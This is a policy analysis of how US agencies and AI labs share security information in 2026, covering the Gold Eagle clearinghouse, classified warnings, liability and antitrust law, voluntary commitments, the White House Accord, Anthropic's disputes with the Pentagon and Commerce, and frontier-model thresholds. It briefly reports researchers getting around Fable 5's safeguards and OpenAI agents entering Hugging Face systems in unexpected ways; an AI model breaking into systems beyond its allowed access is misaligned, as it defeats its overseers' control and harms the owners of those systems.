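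Gold Eagle coordinates this work but does not order companies to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains. Its main advantage is that the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell software makers which flaws to patch first. It can also tell a water company how to protect old equipment that nobody can patch. No public rule determines which operators hear of a flaw first.

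The order also directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, so that several companies don't all scan the same program. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, says in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks Gold Eagle could more realistically coordinate the government's own scans.

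Speed will largely determine whether the scheme is useful. Hackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of learning about a flaw, and the security company Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after attacks. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

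Critics also question why the Treasury is in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Claude Mythos, but Moussouris says software makers and researchers have built trust with the CERT Coordination Center over decades and have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, would rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships instead. CISA is also missing from the White House's Super Intelligence Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

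Stamos sees no need for a government clearinghouse, because private companies are already doing this work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have each started projects. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also prefers a decentralised approach, in which labs give software makers direct access to their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It warns that a state clearinghouse would let officials see more of labs' algorithms and parameters. But Section 2(d) concerns flaws in software and does not require a lab to hand over a model. The best reason to have Gold Eagle is that the government has intelligence on foreign hackers that private projects lack.

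Labs have a better reason to worry about the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and helped to set up the clearinghouse. Section 2(d) does not forbid the agency from exploiting a flaw that a lab has reported. A public rule that officials may use these reports only for repairs would take some opportunities away from the NSA, but it would give labs more confidence in the scheme.

### A warning of theft

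The NSA might intercept a message in which foreign hackers discuss a stolen key to a lab's cloud storage. A key is a long password that one program uses to log in to another. The Chinese state-linked group Silk Typhoon has already used stolen keys to take data, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

The analyst's report is top secret because it would reveal that the NSA can read the group's messages. If the lab suddenly replaces that one key, the hackers may guess how it knew and change their methods. The NSA would then lose a source that might have protected other victims. Before anyone calls the lab, an official has to decide whether the warning is worth that risk.

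The usual compromise is a "tearline", a short version of the intelligence that leaves out how the agency got it. It might advise the lab to replace every storage key issued before November 1. The FBI or CISA can give it to someone without a security clearance, and an engineer could act on it the same day.

The engineer also needs to know whether the thieves have already copied anything. The best clue would be the internet address they used, which the engineer could search for in the lab's records. The NSA may hesitate to release the address, because only a few people might know it.

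To read the full report, the lab's head of security needs a personal clearance, which requires a government sponsor and can take many months. To keep the report in its own building, the lab also needs a facility clearance, for which officials examine its premises, managers and foreign investors. Small labs are less likely to have either. Even in a large lab, the engineer who manages the keys may not have a clearance, in which case a head of security who has read the report can't tell the engineer which address to look for.

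Agencies could reduce the delay by writing the tearline at the same time as the secret report. They could also clear a few engineers in advance, as well as executives, and arrange one-off briefings for labs without cleared staff. But engineers may respond to a vague tearline by looking for a problem that doesn't exist, and every extra person with a clearance could leak the secret.

Labs might get more warnings if the government designated AI as critical infrastructure, as it has done for 16 sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to do this, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation brings real-time threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free. The proposed sector would include any organisation whose main purpose is to develop or run AI systems, so small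 labs could qualify. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead it. A designation wouldn't declassify anything, so labs would still need tearlines and clearances.

### Protection from lawsuits and regulators

If the engineer finds the thieves' address in the lab's records, other labs will want it too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such details with the government or with one another. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include signs of an attack, software flaws and ways of defeating a security control. Nobody can sue a company for sharing these indicators if it follows the law's procedures. Government bodies may not use the indicators they receive to regulate the company's lawful activities.

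This protection expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The law first lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. During the first lapse, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not answer, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2026), another think tank, points out that the planned AI information-sharing centre would also rely on the law's framework.

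Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the law for ten years in the annual defence bill, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only with a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul accuses the cybersecurity agency CISA of threatening free speech through its past work on disinformation, an accusation the Biden administration denied. The Trump administration wants a renewal without conditions.

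Companies have also lost the protection that CIPAC, a Homeland Security advisory council, gave to joint meetings with officials. According to FDD, they were still waiting in February 2026 to hear whether CIPAC's planned successor, ANCHOR, would offer the same protection. Without it, a lab may send officials a written report but avoid a meeting where several labs could compare what they have seen.

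The protections for companies that report to Gold Eagle are less clear. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank's report could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. For example, if hackers exploited a flaw a week after the bank reported it, customers could use the report to show that the bank had known. A lab that reported a flaw in its own systems would run the same risk. The 2015 law might cover such reports, but there was little detail about companies' protections, according to Shane Barney, a former federal security official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Barney proposed new legal protection for companies that report voluntarily.

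Such protection could make it harder for victims to prove that a company ignored a known danger. Congress could reduce this problem by shielding only the report itself, so that victims could still use the company's internal emails. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would shield incident reports in this way.

### Sharing among competitors

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all sue, so a promise not to sue from one of them does not fully protect a lab.

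The 2015 law exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from competition law, so while it remains in force, labs can tell each other about an attempted theft. It probably does not cover a lab's discovery that its new model can help design a virus. A court would probably judge a simple warning about that discovery by the rule of reason. The labs would face more legal risk if they also agreed to stop training similar models, because a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict output.

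Felstead compares four versions of such a pause, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, and shows that the legal risk depends heavily on the form. A lab that pauses without any agreement is unlikely to break competition law. A contract among labs to pause carries the most risk. Labs could instead each promise a shared auditor that they will pause when any lab's model fails a test. This is still risky, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give them a better argument that the arrangement should be judged under the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, labs do not violate competition law by obeying it.

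The fear that competition law prevents labs from sharing information is partly exaggerated. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models without needing a new law. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can stop labs from working together, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance.

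Guidance would be quick and cheap to issue, but it would not bind states or private companies. An act of Congress could bind them, and an existing law on joint research already guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason. But the largest labs could use protected meetings to coordinate their launches, or to agree on safety standards that smaller rivals can't afford. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the protection to a short list of subjects, opening the meetings to labs of any size and requiring records that competition officials can inspect.

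An independent intermediary could also collect findings from several labs, remove the labs' names and give officials a summary. The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, offers this service. It argues that labs face risks under competition law if they share findings directly, that they are reluctant to speak publicly about threats their own systems reveal, and that the government lacks the technical depth to keep up. These claims support the institute's own business, and the first is too broad, given the exemption for cyber threats. An illegal agreement between competitors is also still illegal if they coordinate through an intermediary.

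The institute's case is strongest for sensitive findings that a lab would never publish under its own name. Removing the name makes the lab more willing to share, but it also prevents officials from asking that lab for details or checking whether it fixed the problem. The intermediary could solve this by keeping a record of the names and passing on officials' questions, but that record would be a target for hackers.

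### The distillation advisory

Governments can avoid many of these obstacles by publishing what they know. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

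A public advisory reaches a lab of 60 people at the same time as it reaches OpenAI, and nobody needs a security clearance to read it. It also reduces the labs' risk under competition law. If American labs agreed among themselves to cut off a Chinese rival, the rival could accuse them of an illegal boycott. When each lab reads the same advisory and decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge.

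Publication also warns the accused companies, which can then change their methods. A company's name is of limited use to an engineer if it buys access through intermediaries or false accounts. The engineer needs to know how those accounts behave and who pays for them, which agencies may want to share privately. A public advisory works best alongside a private channel for these details.

Publishing an accusation also lets outsiders dispute it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. A lab that heard only the official's view in a secret briefing might spend too much on stopping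 distillation and too little on other threats.

### Pooled files as a target

The more information an agency collects, the more attractive it is to hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns of this risk for federal systems that hold both details of models and data on cyber threats. Moussouris makes the same point about VINCE, where a thief could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of breaking into more than a thousand software companies and projects. According to CSIS, each new partner in a sharing scheme also gives hackers another way in. Government agencies make basic mistakes too. Luta Security reports that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud account in a public code repository for six months.

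Copies of these reports already exist with the people who found the flaws and the companies that have to fix them, but a thief would have to break into many places to collect them all. Pooling the reports makes theft easier, but the clearinghouse can limit the risk by deleting the details soon after users have installed a patch, since most flaws then lose much of their value. If Gold Eagle received 100 reports a day and closed each within seven days, it would hold about 700 open flaws at any time. If each took 60 days, it would hold about 6,000. Hiring more analysts would therefore reduce the number of flaws a thief could steal, as well as speed up repairs.

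Fast patching can't protect industrial equipment that nobody can update, so Gold Eagle should keep details of that equipment's flaws on computers with no internet connection. Files on models also stay dangerous for a long time, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on its successor. Agencies should store these files separately from those on software flaws and give analysts in other agencies only an index of who holds what. An analyst looking for a pattern across labs would then have to ask several offices, which would take longer, but a single break-in would expose much less.

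## What makes labs take part

A lab that lets officials test an unreleased model uses its engineers' time and risks a leak of its most valuable product. It can legally refuse, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. The largest American labs take part anyway, partly for the benefits and partly because refusing has become risky.

Labs that take part can benefit from government expertise. Government specialists can tell a lab whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct, and CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Labs can also benefit from contracts. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). That is a small amount for Anthropic, whose sales were running at more than $47 billion a year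 by May 2026, but it would be a large sum for a lab with 60 employees. Labs have also asked for exemption from certain laws or lawsuits.

A lab that stays out may lose government customers, take more of the blame if its model causes harm, or receive an order under national security law. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become the standard for judging whether a company was careful. A lab that had refused a test would then find it harder to defend itself in court. But a foreign lab such as Mistral may face pressure not to take part, because its own government may object to an American spy agency examining the model.

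State laws require incident reports and risk summaries, but no federal law requires a lab to give officials a model before release.

A lab's motive affects what officials learn. A lab gains from telling officials about an attempted theft because they may help stop it. It gains nothing from admitting that its staff ignored a safety rule, so officials will probably learn of the violation only if the law requires a report or an employee comes forward.

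### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

OpenAI proposed an explicit exchange on March 13, 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) suggested that labs voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they know about risks. In return, participating labs would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models and from some liability.

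The Commerce Department would run the scheme with the White House's AI adviser, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to the government, where officials would bring in experts on national security and economic competition. Labs could test models at secure federal sites and receive classified intelligence about threats. The government would protect the information labs shared and make it easier for them to win contracts.

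Start-ups could join on the same voluntary terms as large companies. They would also get a "sandbox", which usually means a chance to test products under lighter rules. Lehane did not explain what the sandbox would involve, or how much access a company would have to give to earn the legal protection.

The argument for the exchange has four premises:

1. The federal government needs knowledge about frontier models that only the labs have.
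2. Labs need an incentive to share it.
3. State AI laws burden American companies and help their Chinese competitors, so relief from those laws would be a valuable incentive.
4. Federal cooperation with labs would protect the public at least as well as the state laws it replaced.

Few people dispute that the government needs to know what labs know, but it is less clear that labs need legal relief before they will share it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024 without such relief, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in 2026. But all five are among the richest developers, and other companies might need a stronger incentive.

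To show the burden of state laws, Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most bills never become law, and many of these had nothing to do with frontier safety. States were considering rules on topics from deepfakes to bias, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), and the proposed protection would have left those rules in place. The governor had vetoed the one frontier bill that Lehane named, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, as Lehane also argued, but federal regulators would have a similar problem.

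The premise that federal cooperation could replace state law is the weakest. Lehane told Bloomberg that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than the federal alternative. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the federal scheme would not set any rules. A test may show that a model is dangerous, but the lab would not have to fix it or compensate a victim. A lab could therefore have escaped a binding state law by volunteering for a test that had no consequences. Protection from liability would have made this worse, because fear of a lawsuit is a strong reason to act on a bad result.

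The administration also could not have kept its side of the bargain alone, because only Congress can override state laws, as a footnote in the submission acknowledges. The National Law Review later cited this footnote as a problem for President Trump's plan to override them by executive order. The order he signed in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

### How OpenAI's position changed

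In August 2025, OpenAI asked California for a similar exchange, which the state could grant without Congress. It urged the state to treat labs as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026, when OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law, it wanted testing to be compulsory for the most capable models.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
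|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary agreement, or the EU's Code | Mandatory for the most capable models, with no veto |
| State frontier laws | Congress overrides them for companies that take part | California treats those companies as compliant | Congress overrides them once a federal framework is in place |
| Liability | Some protection for companies that take part | No liability rules that drive start-ups out of California | No "blanket safe harbors" |
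| Smaller companies | Free to join; sandbox for start-ups | Exempt from rules that larger companies can bear more easily | Evaluation only for the most capable models |

The 2025 proposals offered relief from state law to labs that volunteered. Under the blueprint, labs would get this relief because a federal law covered the same risks. OpenAI also wanted annual independent audits, and penalties for labs that broke the rules.

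Changes in state law help explain the shift. In March 2025 OpenAI was trying to avoid laws that no state had yet passed. By June 2026 California's law was in force, New York's governor had signed one, and Illinois was close to enacting its own. OpenAI would have had to meet many of the duties in these laws anyway, so a federal version would add fewer new ones than before. It still wanted one national system and wanted labs to decide when to release their models.

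The blueprint calls for preempting state laws only with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", but Khan warns that the framework's tests and auditors would take years to develop. Congress would also have to specify which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks", or courts could spend years deciding.

### How labs kept their earlier promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best test so far of whether labs keep voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters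 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Far more companies got credit for joining a forum than for sharing information with the government. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, but only seven got credit for joining one that shared information about risks. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned through their testing agreements with the institute.

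The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores they describe fit only the lower figure.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit. This is especially likely for promises to share information with governments, because companies may not be free to disclose what they shared. But the White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, so the public could not tell a secretive company from one that had done nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a progress report about six months after making such commitments.

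Labs also make promises in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

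These scores measure what labs promise in writing, and a lab may do more or less than that in practice. Low scores are unsurprising when labs are compared with industries that have managed danger for decades. The wording of the frameworks is more worrying. Most labs use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Several labs measure their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any lab breaking its promise. Some labs have weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

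Vague wording also protects labs from penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. A law that only enforces labs' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes solving this by having the federal government set minimum standards for every framework.

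### The White House Accord

Six companies made a new set of promises on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

Each company that signed the accord to "self-police" AI development promised to put internal controls on its models, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee examine the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

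The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company must form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

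The controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents entered systems at Hugging Face in this way in July.

None of the accord's deadlines covers giving the government a model or an audit report. The accord is mostly about how labs supervise themselves, so officials may learn little from it beyond what companies tell them at meetings. It is more specific than many of the 2023 commitments, and its dates will make a broken promise easier to spot. But the December commitments do not include a public progress report like the one Wang and colleagues recommend.

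The accord has no penalties of its own, but signatories that break it could still face consequences. Two of the task force's leaders come from agencies with leverage. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their practices, and the Pentagon buys AI from several of the signatories.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a disagreement with one part of the government can hurt a lab. During contract negotiations, Anthropic asked that its Claude models not be used to control fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security and that military contractors could no longer do business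 with it.

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one of those laws in March and struck it down on August 27. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. The ruling also ended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

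Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic had not refused to share information. But the government both buys from labs and tests their models, so a lab may worry that a contract dispute will affect how officials treat its next model. The government's position was also inconsistent, since the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk.

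Anthropic could afford the fight. Its annualised sales rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, even though some defence contractors stopped using its models. A small lab that depended on a few government contracts might not survive the months before a court ruled.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls, with penalties if the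 company did not comply.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration's order restricted access to the two models by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic responded by shutting out all customers. The order did not require a full withdrawal, but Anthropic wanted to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably, it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

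Anthropic argued that rival models, including OpenAI's, could do the same things (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But officials had reason to worry about a widely available model with a known weakness, and could not wait months for Congress to act.

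Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI had judged its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to its frontier models, share jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*.

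The pressure therefore led to a better safeguard and gave the government more access. But Anthropic made these promises while two of its best products were off the market, so it is hard to call them voluntary. Anthropic had let CAISI test its models since 2024 without such an order. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called the episode a reversal of the administration's promise not to force labs to comply.

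### Are officials holding back releases?

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed. That is plausible, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

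Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, claiming that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it doesn't list any cases. In the three publicly known cases, officials objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations, restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. These cases show that the government interfered repeatedly in the spring and early summer of 2026, but "regularly preventing" releases is too strong, because GPT-5.6 was delayed only briefly and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already been released when they were restricted.

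The part about unspecified criteria is better supported. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the White House has not published its August framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this secrecy. Secrecy also makes the first part of the claim hard to check, because a lab that delayed a launch at an official's request might never say so.

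### Capture and coercion

People worry that these arrangements could lead to capture, which would make officials too lenient. They also worry about the opposite problem, coercion, in which officials use their powers to punish a lab or demand favours.

There is some circumstantial evidence of capture. The role that CAISI received in June 2025 looks much like the one OpenAI had proposed in March. Both included a single point of contact in the Commerce Department, voluntary testing, comparisons with foreign models and a search for backdoors. OpenAI may have influenced the decision, or the administration may have wanted the same things for its own reasons. But OpenAI did not get the relief from state laws it wanted in return.

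Capture could become a bigger problem if CAISI gains power to set binding rules. Agencies that make such rules normally have to announce changes, take public comments and give reasons, but Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint omits this process.

The evidence of coercion is more direct. A judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and the company promised the government more access while the company was under export controls. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, or favour a lab in which his family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The Center strongly criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

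Coercion hasn't stopped the labs from taking part. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that the dispute might hinder later cooperation, but Anthropic signed the accord three months afterwards. Coercion may have made the labs less candid, though, which is harder to observe. CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the export controls, so an engineer who finds a new jailbreak may hesitate to tell CAISI if the report could lead to another order.

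Clear legal limits on emergency powers would encourage labs to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting senior officials stop a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep its restrictions on Anthropic. A judge could then have considered whether rival models were equally dangerous.

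On June 10, two days before the export controls, Anthropic had itself published a plan to give officials formal power to block or reverse the release of models that failed tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Such a power would be less open to abuse if Congress also barred officials from using a lab's voluntary disclosures against it in contract disputes. Officials would still need to be able to act on a disclosure that revealed an immediate danger.

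## Making the channels work for labs of different sizes

The five labs with publicly known CAISI agreements are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Each is a very large company or belongs to one. In June 2026 the White House tried to add Meta, calling on it to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. No public record shows that Meta has signed since then, or that any small lab has. Some of the five publish the parameters of their smaller models, but no lab that mainly makes open-weight models is known to have an agreement.

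Nothing in NIST's announcement of the May agreements restricts them to large companies. But the announcement leaves out most of the terms, so a small lab can't have its lawyer review them before it calls CAISI.

Small labs know even less about the August framework for Executive Order 14409. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Companies that were not invited "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Developers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit a model.

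Startups that build on other companies' models have one limited way to share safety information with government. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, and New York will too, so a company like Harvey could report an incident involving a model it buys from another company. But officials in both states must review reports from frontier developers, while they only "may" review reports from the public.

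### Four ways to decide who is covered

A government that wants to cover the most dangerous models and leave other developers alone has to choose criteria for deciding which developers to include. Lawmakers and officials have used computing power, revenue, the measured abilities of models, and developers' own requests.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a lab can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

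Such a run, at 10²⁶ operations, would take roughly 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $140 million to rent. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost.

A lab can estimate its computing use before it starts training, and an auditor can check the figure against the bills. But computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for ability, as Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes, because better training methods may let later models match today's best with less computing power. Distillation adds to the problem, because a small lab can build on a large model that someone else paid to train. The first version of New York's RAISE Act therefore also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra, but the amended Act does not.

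California places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has both of California's thresholds, but exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized", so labs can expect the same two thresholds under Illinois's SB 315.

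Revenue is easy to check and roughly indicates which labs can afford the paperwork. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a lab can train a powerful model with investors' money before it has many customers. It also lags, so a lab whose sales pass $500 million in February 2027 will not count as large until January 2028.

In California and New York, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. New York's attorney general can seek the Act's main fines only from large developers, so a smaller lab that hides an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

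The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its abilities or reach. Small firms still have to assess and reduce the risks of such models, but the Code of Practice allows for fewer reporting duties and lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These terms also apply to some mid-sized firms with fewer than 750 employees.

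Executive Order 14409 bases its threshold on a model's measured ability, at least for hacking. The Federal Register text applies the threshold to "AI models" and mentions neither the developer's size nor whether it publishes the parameters. Of the four tests, only this one directly measures what officials are worried about.

The classified threshold is also the hardest for a lab to apply to itself, because the tasks and the passing score are secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether the framework would cover models they were still developing. A lab can run public hacking tests, but it doesn't know what score on those tests corresponds to the classified threshold.

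Letting the lab see the secret tasks would not fully solve this. A model may fail a task in one attempt but succeed with good tools and a thousand attempts, so the lab would also need to know how the NSA runs the test. The model also keeps changing until training ends. And the August framework refers to "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a standard that can rise whenever a competitor releases something better.

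Keeping the tasks secret is useful because a lab that knew them could train its model to fail them. But officials could still publish a warning level on a public test, above which a lab should contact them. If they set this level well below the real threshold, it would reveal little.

California's law takes the opposite approach to the order. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer, both of which are hard with a classified threshold.

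The fourth test is a request from the developer. A lab can ask the government whether its model is covered. This takes little effort and could identify a model that no formula would. But careful labs are the most likely to ask. A small lab may not know that its model is good at hacking, because nobody there has tested it.

### Three labs under the same rules

Three invented labs show how these tests work together.

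Alder has $10 billion in annual revenue. It has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that it keeps on its own computers.

Birch has 60 employees and $50 million in revenue. It has spent its investors' money on one training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $280 million at the prices above. Its model is also closed.

Cedar has eight employees and $2 million in revenue. It spent about $1.4 million and 10²⁴ operations training a small model, partly on the outputs of a stronger model. The small model turns out to be excellent at breaking into computers, and Cedar plans to publish its parameters.

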